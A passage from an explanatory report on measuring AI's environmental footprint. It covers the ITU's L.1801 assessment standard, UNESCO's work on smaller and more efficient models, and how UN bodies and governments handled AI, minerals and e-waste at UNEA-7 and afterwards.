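The usual way to estimate the electricity used in training is to multiply the power of the graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) by the hours they run and the share of their capacity in use. For example, 1,000 GPUs of 0.7 kW each, running for 1,000 hours at 80% of capacity, use 560,000 kWh. If cooling and other overheads add a quarter, the total is 700,000 kWh. At the review's approximate grid emission factors, generating that electricity would emit 35 tonnes of carbon dioxide in France and 560 tonnes in Poland.

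Each step can introduce errors. Researchers often take the power draw from the chip's specification instead of measuring it, and leave out the surrounding processors, memory and network equipment. They may not know which grid supplied the electricity. They also tend to count only the final training run, although the ITU review warns that earlier experiments and abandoned versions can produce more emissions in total.

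Dividing the training emissions among queries requires another guess, because nobody knows in advance how many queries a model will answer. Training adds 5.6 grams to each query if the Polish model answers 100 million in its lifetime, but 0.056 grams if it answers 10 billion. A company that wants a low figure can get one by predicting that its model will be popular.

The working group found that the evidence on inference, the everyday running of a finished model, was no better. Few studies measure it under real conditions, and almost none examine how users affect it by writing long prompts, retrying failed ones or choosing a large model for a trivial task. Results are hard to compare because studies report them per token (a piece of text, often part of a word), per query, per session or per user. Most report only carbon emissions. The group recommended also publishing the underlying kilowatt-hours,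 litres of water and minerals used, partly because market-based accounting can hide the resource use behind a carbon figure.

### The L.1801 standard

The ITU has responded to these problems with a technical standard, Recommendation L.1801, ITU's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), which it approved on 6 February 2026. The listed supporters include Nokia, Orange, ZTE, two Chinese telecoms operators, Colombia and the French telecoms regulator, but none of the large American AI developers. ETSI, a European standards organisation, developed the text jointly with the ITU and has a technically equivalent version, ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026).

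The standard adapts ordinary life cycle assessment to AI. An analyst first defines the study's purpose and chooses a "functional unit", the amount of service to assess. For a chatbot, this might be a certain number of tokens in the prompt, the model's hidden reasoning and the answer. The analyst then sets the system's boundaries and collects data on materials, energy and equipment for each stage. Finally, the analyst calculates the environmental impacts, tests how uncertain the results are, and writes a report that states all assumptions.

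Much of the guidance covers how to assign environmental impacts. Initial training counts as production, like the making of the servers, while inference and later retraining count as use. The report must show training separately. If several systems share a data centre, the analyst divides its full life-cycle impact among them according to use. The same method applies to a general-purpose model on which other companies build their own, but the analyst again has to estimate future use.

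This addresses several of the gaps from the 2025 review. Assessments should now include early experiments and give measured energy data priority over estimates. But the functional unit remains a problem, because counting tokens is much easier than judging their quality. A model that gives a short wrong answer may look better than one that gives a long correct answer, unless the analyst accounts for quality. ETSI admits that this is difficult for text, and warns that assessments may become "very complex" when several AI agents work together, an increasingly common way to use AI.

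The standard is weaker than the review in two respects. First, climate change is the only impact that every assessment must cover. ETSI recommends including others, such as water and mineral use, but an analyst can leave them out and still comply. Second, the standard gives preference to market-based emission factors where they are available, and describes them as the most accurate. For an AI system in the invented company's data centres, this would reduce the reported emissions from electricity in the first year to a tenth of the location-based figure. The assessment report must still give the energy used for training and inference, so a reader who knows where the data centre is can calculate the location-based figure.

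The standard also covers the first-order, second-order and higher-order effects of using AI. The first two are roughly the direct and indirect effects described earlier. ETSI illustrates all three with programmers who use AI to write code. The first-order effects include their share of the AI system's footprint. Second-order effects include changes in how the programmers use online forums and in how long the finished software takes to run. Higher-order effects include new products that AI-written code makes possible, such as vehicles that drive themselves at high speed.

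To assess these, the analyst compares users' activities with a credible "reference situation". For a historical comparison, this means observing what users did before they had the system. The method has guidance only for greenhouse gases, and it is hard to apply. Many programmers, for example, have used AI for years, so their earlier habits may be impossible to observe. The standard allows a comparison with a previous AI system instead, but that answers a narrower question.

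L.1801 explicitly leaves out national and worldwide totals, which a future standard may cover. This limit is sensible because assessments of separate systems would overlap, use different units and miss any system nobody had assessed. The standard can help a hospital choose between two AI systems, but a government can't use it to work out how much electricity or water AI uses in its country. The ITU's expert group on indicators is working on national figures for emissions and energy use, but for the whole tech sector rather than AI alone.

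### Smaller models and shorter answers

UNESCO has studied how to make individual uses of AI more efficient. For *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger* (2025), it worked with computer scientists at University College London, who tested openly available language models on routine tasks such as summarising, translating and answering questions. Their baseline was Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output).

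Replacing a general-purpose model with a small one built for a single task saved the most energy, up to 90%. Shortening prompts and answers saved more than 50%. The length of the answer usually affects energy use more than the length of the prompt, because a model processes the prompt largely in one go but produces its answer one token at a time. Compressing the model saved up to 44%. The main compression technique was quantization, which stores the model's parameters with fewer digits and so reduces the work of moving and multiplying them. According to UNESCO, none of these changes reduced accuracy.

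Each saving applies only to the electricity still used after the others, so if compression saves 44% and shorter text halves the rest, the combined saving is 72%, not 94%. These percentages are also the best results for particular tasks, and a small translation model can't replace a large model for a difficult legal or scientific problem. Still, a ministry that translates the same number of documents every year could save most of the electricity it uses for that work, at little cost.

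Lower energy use per query need not reduce AI's total energy use. If each query takes 90% less energy and people make ten times as many, the total stays the same. Cheaper queries encourage more use, because companies can afford to add AI to products where it was previously too expensive, and data-centre operators have a strong incentive to sell the capacity they free up. UNCTAD's example of mobile networks, where traffic grew faster than efficiency, followed the same pattern.

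These prompts may also be a small part of the problem. UNESCO estimated that people's prompts to generative AI use 310 gigawatt-hours a year, at 0.34 Wh each, which implies about 2.5 billion prompts a day. The annual figure is less than 0.1% of the 415 TWh that the IEA estimated for all data centres in 2024. Cutting the energy used by every prompt by 90% would barely change the data-centre total, most of which goes to other computing, including training AI models and heavier uses such as video.

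## International coordination: what the four bodies recommend and what governments have accepted

A company or ministry can cut the energy it uses per prompt on its own, but other measures are harder for one country to take alone. A government that forces AI companies to publish their water use may lose a data centre to a neighbour that doesn't, and one that raises its mining taxes may lose a mine. All four UN bodies have proposed ways for countries to act together, though with different aims.

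### What each body proposes

Most of the entries below come from the bodies' own documents. Entries marked "consultation" are priorities that, according to UNEP, participants named at a July 2025 meeting held by UNEP, the ITU and the World Meteorological Organization. They are not official positions of the agencies.

| | UNESCO | UNCTAD | UNEP | ITU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common measurement | Assess impacts; no set method | Better data; include digital technology in international environmental assessments | Standard procedures for measuring AI's impact | Technical standards, including L.1801 |
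| Disclosure | No duty to publish | Global reporting standards | Laws requiring companies to disclose direct impacts | Publish energy, water and mineral use as well as carbon |
| Mining and minerals | Assess the impact of extraction | Mining standards; a tax regime to share mineral rents | Trace critical minerals (consultation) | Trace critical minerals (consultation) |
| Waste | No specific measure | Basel Convention compliance; global standards for repair and recycling | Reuse components; national e-waste laws (consultation) | National e-waste laws (consultation) |
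| Support for developing countries | Help with national assessments | Capacity building and a larger share of the value | Capacity building (consultation) | Capacity building (consultation) |
| Forum for cooperation | National governments, with UNESCO's help | Existing UN digital and environmental processes | Environmental treaties (consultation) | Standards bodies |

All four bodies want better measurement, and three want companies to publish the results. UNEP makes the firmest demand, which is that governments develop regulations, with its support, requiring companies to disclose the direct environmental consequences of AI products and services. UNCTAD wants countries to require reports from data centres and to agree on global reporting standards. The ITU supplies methods but can't require anyone to use them. These proposals depend on each other because, without a common method, one company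 could report location-based emissions while its competitor reports market-based ones, and companies with the worst figures could withhold them if no law required disclosure.

UNEP recommends compulsory disclosure only for direct effects, which is sensible because companies' estimates of wider effects would be almost impossible to audit. Its recommendation on data centres is weaker. It says countries should encourage operators to use renewable energy and to offset their emissions, which means paying for reductions elsewhere. Offsets don't reduce the strain on the local power grid or on the river that supplies the cooling water. UNEP also recommends that companies make their algorithms more efficient and recycle water, and that governments build AI policy into their wider environmental rules.

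None of UNEP's five recommendations deals with mining. UNCTAD lists seven international measures for the production stage alone, including standards for responsible mining, limits on minerals that may fuel conflict, and an international tax regime to share mineral rents fairly between producing and consuming countries. A rent is what a mine earns beyond all its costs, including a normal profit. If a ton of metal costs $6,000 to produce, including that profit, and sells for $10,000, the rent is $4,000. The producing country could tax much of this without making the mine unprofitable, but a company that can choose between countries can use one government's offer to bargain for lower taxes from another.

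UNCTAD proposes that neighbouring countries bargain jointly with mining companies. A global tax regime would be much harder to negotiate, because much of the money would come from companies and buyers in other countries. UNCTAD's list of options doesn't include a tax rate or an organisation to host the talks.

On waste, UNCTAD wants governments to enforce the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous waste. The treaty requires exporters to obtain the receiving country's consent, and since January 2025 this has applied to all electronic waste. But exporters can get round it by describing broken equipment as second-hand goods, so UNCTAD also suggests extending "producer responsibility" across borders. Under producer responsibility, a manufacturer pays for collecting and recycling what it sells, and UNCTAD's proposal would apply this even after a product is exported. At present, a fee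 paid on a laptop in Germany generally stays there, even if the laptop ends up on a dump in Ghana.

The four bodies differ most over who benefits from digital technology and who bears its burdens. UNCTAD makes this its central question, for reasons given in its account of unequal exchange. It invokes "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that every country must protect the environment but that richer countries, which have done more of the damage, must do more. UNEP lists unequal benefits and burdens as one of eight challenges, but its five recommendations would do little to change them. For example, if every data centre reported its full footprint, the Democratic Republic of the Congo would know more about where its cobalt goes but would not earn more per ton.

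UNCTAD says that no inclusive global framework covers digital technology and the environment together. It wants the UN's digital forums to discuss the environment, and bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to pay more attention to digitalization, but it doesn't propose a new organisation. UNEP, the ITU and France have set up the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which is voluntary. According to UNEP, the coalition had more than 90 members at its launch in Paris in February 2025, including 37 companies but only 11 countries.

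### Coordinating the standards

The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026) is the most detailed joint proposal so far. France's environment ministry led the work, which brought together experts from the ITU and two other standards organisations, ISO and IEEE. UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were partners, and a UNEP official contributed. UNCTAD took no part, and the paper does not discuss how countries should share the benefits and burdens of AI.

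The paper addresses the risk of conflicting standards, which the standards bodies have partly created themselves. By early 2026 ISO, the ITU and Europe's standards organisations had all published documents on AI's environmental impact, and IEEE and the European bodies were preparing more. If two standards divide the footprint of a shared data centre differently, a company can choose the one that assigns it the smaller share. The paper aims for standards that don't conflict, but it does not pick one for everybody to use.

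They set out what a good assessment should contain, and in places they ask for more than L.1801 requires. The indicators should include water and raw materials as well as energy and greenhouse gases. An assessment should also consider a model's "genealogy". For example, a small model trained on the outputs of a large one appears to have a very low impact unless the developer counts part of the large model's training. Assessors should describe indirect effects at least in words, and keep them separate from direct effects so that hoped-for savings in transport don't obscure the electricity used.

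The contributors accept, however, that first assessments might cover only greenhouse gases, because energy data are easier to obtain than data on water or materials. This may be the only practical way to start, but it could leave the effects on water and minerals unassessed for years.

The work programme includes an ITU standard for adding up AI's impact by city, by country and worldwide, which L.1801 does not cover. The contributors tentatively expect it in 2027. They acknowledge that it may go unused because of cost, industry reluctance and the lack of enforcement, and only governments can enforce it.

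### Kenya's resolution on AI

Governments had a chance to take up some of these ideas at the seventh UN Environment Assembly (UNEA-7) in Nairobi in December 2025. In October, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, had presented a draft resolution, "Safe, Responsible, and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and Planet". According to Capital FM's *Kenya leads global push for safe, sustainable AI*, a UNEP technical paper provided its scientific and policy basis.

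Naliaka (2025) reported in *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly* that the draft covered AI from mining and manufacture to energy use and disposal. UNEP would compile national data in a "Global Stocktake Report" before the next Assembly. Kenya also proposed voluntary guidelines, along with financial and technical support for developing countries, but even at this stage it did not ask for binding rules on AI's footprint.

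The fullest public account of the negotiations is *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) by IISD, a research institute that reports on UN environmental talks, though it seldom identifies the countries on each side. One dispute concerned a passage encouraging water efficiency in AI infrastructure and other ways to reduce AI's water and energy use. Many delegates called the wording overly prescriptive and wanted more work to make it "future proofed". Others replied that AI is not new and that its impacts on water and energy are well documented.

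A resolution that favoured one cooling technique could soon be out of date or do harm in some places, so the objection has some merit. But encouraging efficiency doesn't favour any technique or require anyone to act. The reply overstated the quality of the data, though the risk to dry river basins is clear enough.

Negotiators also disagreed about whether to mention AI's life cycle. An earlier draft asked UNEP to explore the benefits, risks and impacts of AI "systems across their lifecycle". Kenya, Norway, Colombia and the European Union supported this wording, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted to delete it. The final text omits the life cycle and the earlier references to AI's water and energy consumption. Governments had previously accepted stronger wording. UNESCO's members agreed to life-cycle wording in 2021, and in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement,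 states undertook to "promote sustainability across the life cycle of digital technologies".

Devex's *Governments adopt UNEA-7 resolution on critical minerals and metals* and Citizen Digital's *Kenya leads global breakthrough for sustainable Artificial Intelligence at UNEA 7* both described the AI resolution as addressing energy and water use, but IISD's summary of the adopted text mentions neither. The two articles may have been describing the resolution's general subject or an earlier draft.

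A dispute over funding nearly blocked the resolution. Saudi Arabia and Iran insisted that money should flow mainly from developed to developing countries, while the United Kingdom and the EU wanted it to come from all sources. The compromise encourages all countries to "enhance partnerships" that can raise money, but does not require developed countries to pay. On 10 December the chair of the main committee announced that delegates had not reached consensus. They settled the text informally the next day, according to UNEP's *Draft resolutions and decisions clustering* (2025), and the Assembly adopted it on 12 December as resolution 9.

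The Assembly asked UNEP, "subject to the availability of resources", to use AI transparently and with human oversight in its own work, to explore AI's environmental benefits, risks and impacts and publish an information report on them, and to help governments and others exchange knowledge voluntarily. The Assembly also said states should cooperate to minimise AI's environmental impacts and improve the quality of environmental data. IISD's summary does not include UNEP's first two recommendations, a common method for measuring AI's footprint and a disclosure rule.

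The EU co-sponsored the resolution. The Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* called the final version "less ambitious than what we had hoped for" but said that it gave UNEP a clear mandate. With that mandate, UNEP can now seek money for work on AI that its member states have requested. UNEP can probably still study mines and scrapyards, since "impacts" is a broad word, but the governments that opposed the life-cycle wording could then point out that the Assembly left it out.

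### Minerals and waste

Resolution 3, on minerals, was weakened more before it was adopted. Colombia and Oman proposed an expert group to examine options for international instruments, including legally binding ones. Colombia had been promoting a binding agreement on tracing minerals since October 2024. Supporters, including Nsama Chikwanka, director of the campaign group Publish What You Pay Zambia, argued that national laws are too weak to control multinational mining companies (*Proposal for global minerals deal meets opposition as China looks away*, 2025).

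Saudi Arabia, Iran and Russia opposed the proposal, as did Uganda and Egypt, unlike most African countries. Chile wanted to narrow it to voluntary cooperation on illegal mining. These divisions are a problem for UNCTAD's plans, which assume that mineral producers have a common interest in stronger rules. Chile is one of the world's largest producers of copper and lithium, so in theory it could gain if companies can no longer play producers off against each other. But a country with large mines and its own regulator may prefer to set its own terms.

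Some delegates worried about the workload and mandate of a new body, and others wanted a guarantee that it would not lead to treaty negotiations. Colombia and Oman scaled back their proposal to a task force with no power to take decisions, but the Assembly did not accept that either. Instead, it asked UNEP to convene "dialogues" on international cooperation, recovering minerals from mining waste, best practice, and the technical and financial capacities of developing countries. UNEP will report the results to UNEA-8 in December 2027. The resolution specifies that the dialogues do not open a new negotiating track.

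Charlotte Boyer of the Natural Resource Governance Institute told Mongabay (*Minerals treaty proposed by Colombia, Oman gets pushback at UN meeting*, 2026) that the resolution was a step towards better protection but left a gap between the damage and the global response. The EEB, a network of European environmental groups, credited it with clearer follow-up than earlier minerals resolutions in *UNEA7 misses the opportunity to bring about a global minerals framework*. The previous Assembly, in 2024, had also weakened a minerals text. According to LSE's *Managing the environmental risks of minerals and metals mining*, many states had wanted a global study of existing agreements, but the Assembly settled for an online "knowledge hub" of good practices. The United States had first proposed the "knowledge hub" wording.

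The final resolution also left out traceability, according to Eco-Business' *Global treaty to trace critical minerals stalls amid uncertainty*. Traceability would have been hard to achieve even with a treaty, because once a refinery mixes cobalt from ten mines, nobody can tell from the metal which mine it came from. A tracing system therefore has to rely on records from every company in the supply chain.

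UNCTAD's proposal on waste fared better, perhaps because a treaty already exists. In a separate resolution on chemicals and waste, the Assembly urged parties to the Basel Convention to ensure compliance, so that no country receives waste it cannot manage safely. The resolution covers hazardous waste in general. The United States has never ratified the convention. South Korea withdrew its draft resolution on the circular economy in November.

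### Developments in 2026

IISD's summary gives no deadline for UNEP's report on AI, but UNEA-8 is the obvious occasion for it. When the Assembly made its request, UNEP was already preparing guidance on assessing and reducing AI's environmental impacts and on making national digital policies greener.

In June 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on AI companies to disclose the carbon, water and land that their systems use, and to run their data centres and supply chains on clean power, according to The Next Web's *UN urges AI firms to come clean on their environmental costs* (2026). In 2025 he had called on technology companies to run all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

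According to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, Guterres's appeal drew on the UN University's report, which went further and urged governments to require standardised reporting. Guterres cannot compel companies to report, so they can choose what to reveal.

The United States, which has the most influence over these companies, has moved away from UN coordination. At the close of UNEA-7 it dissociated itself from every resolution and decision, including those on AI and minerals. Its delegation complained of "bloated multilateralism" and rejected anything that would create new mandates for UNEP. The EU valued such a mandate more than anything else in the AI resolution. The Assembly adopted the minerals text by consensus. Devex reported that 186 countries had agreed to it, but that is the UN's figure for countries registered at the meeting.

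In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including UNCTAD and the UN University. The United States had already announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO, and that withdrawal is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. The January order did not include UNEP or the ITU. ITU membership lets American officials and companies help write the standards for measuring AI's footprint.
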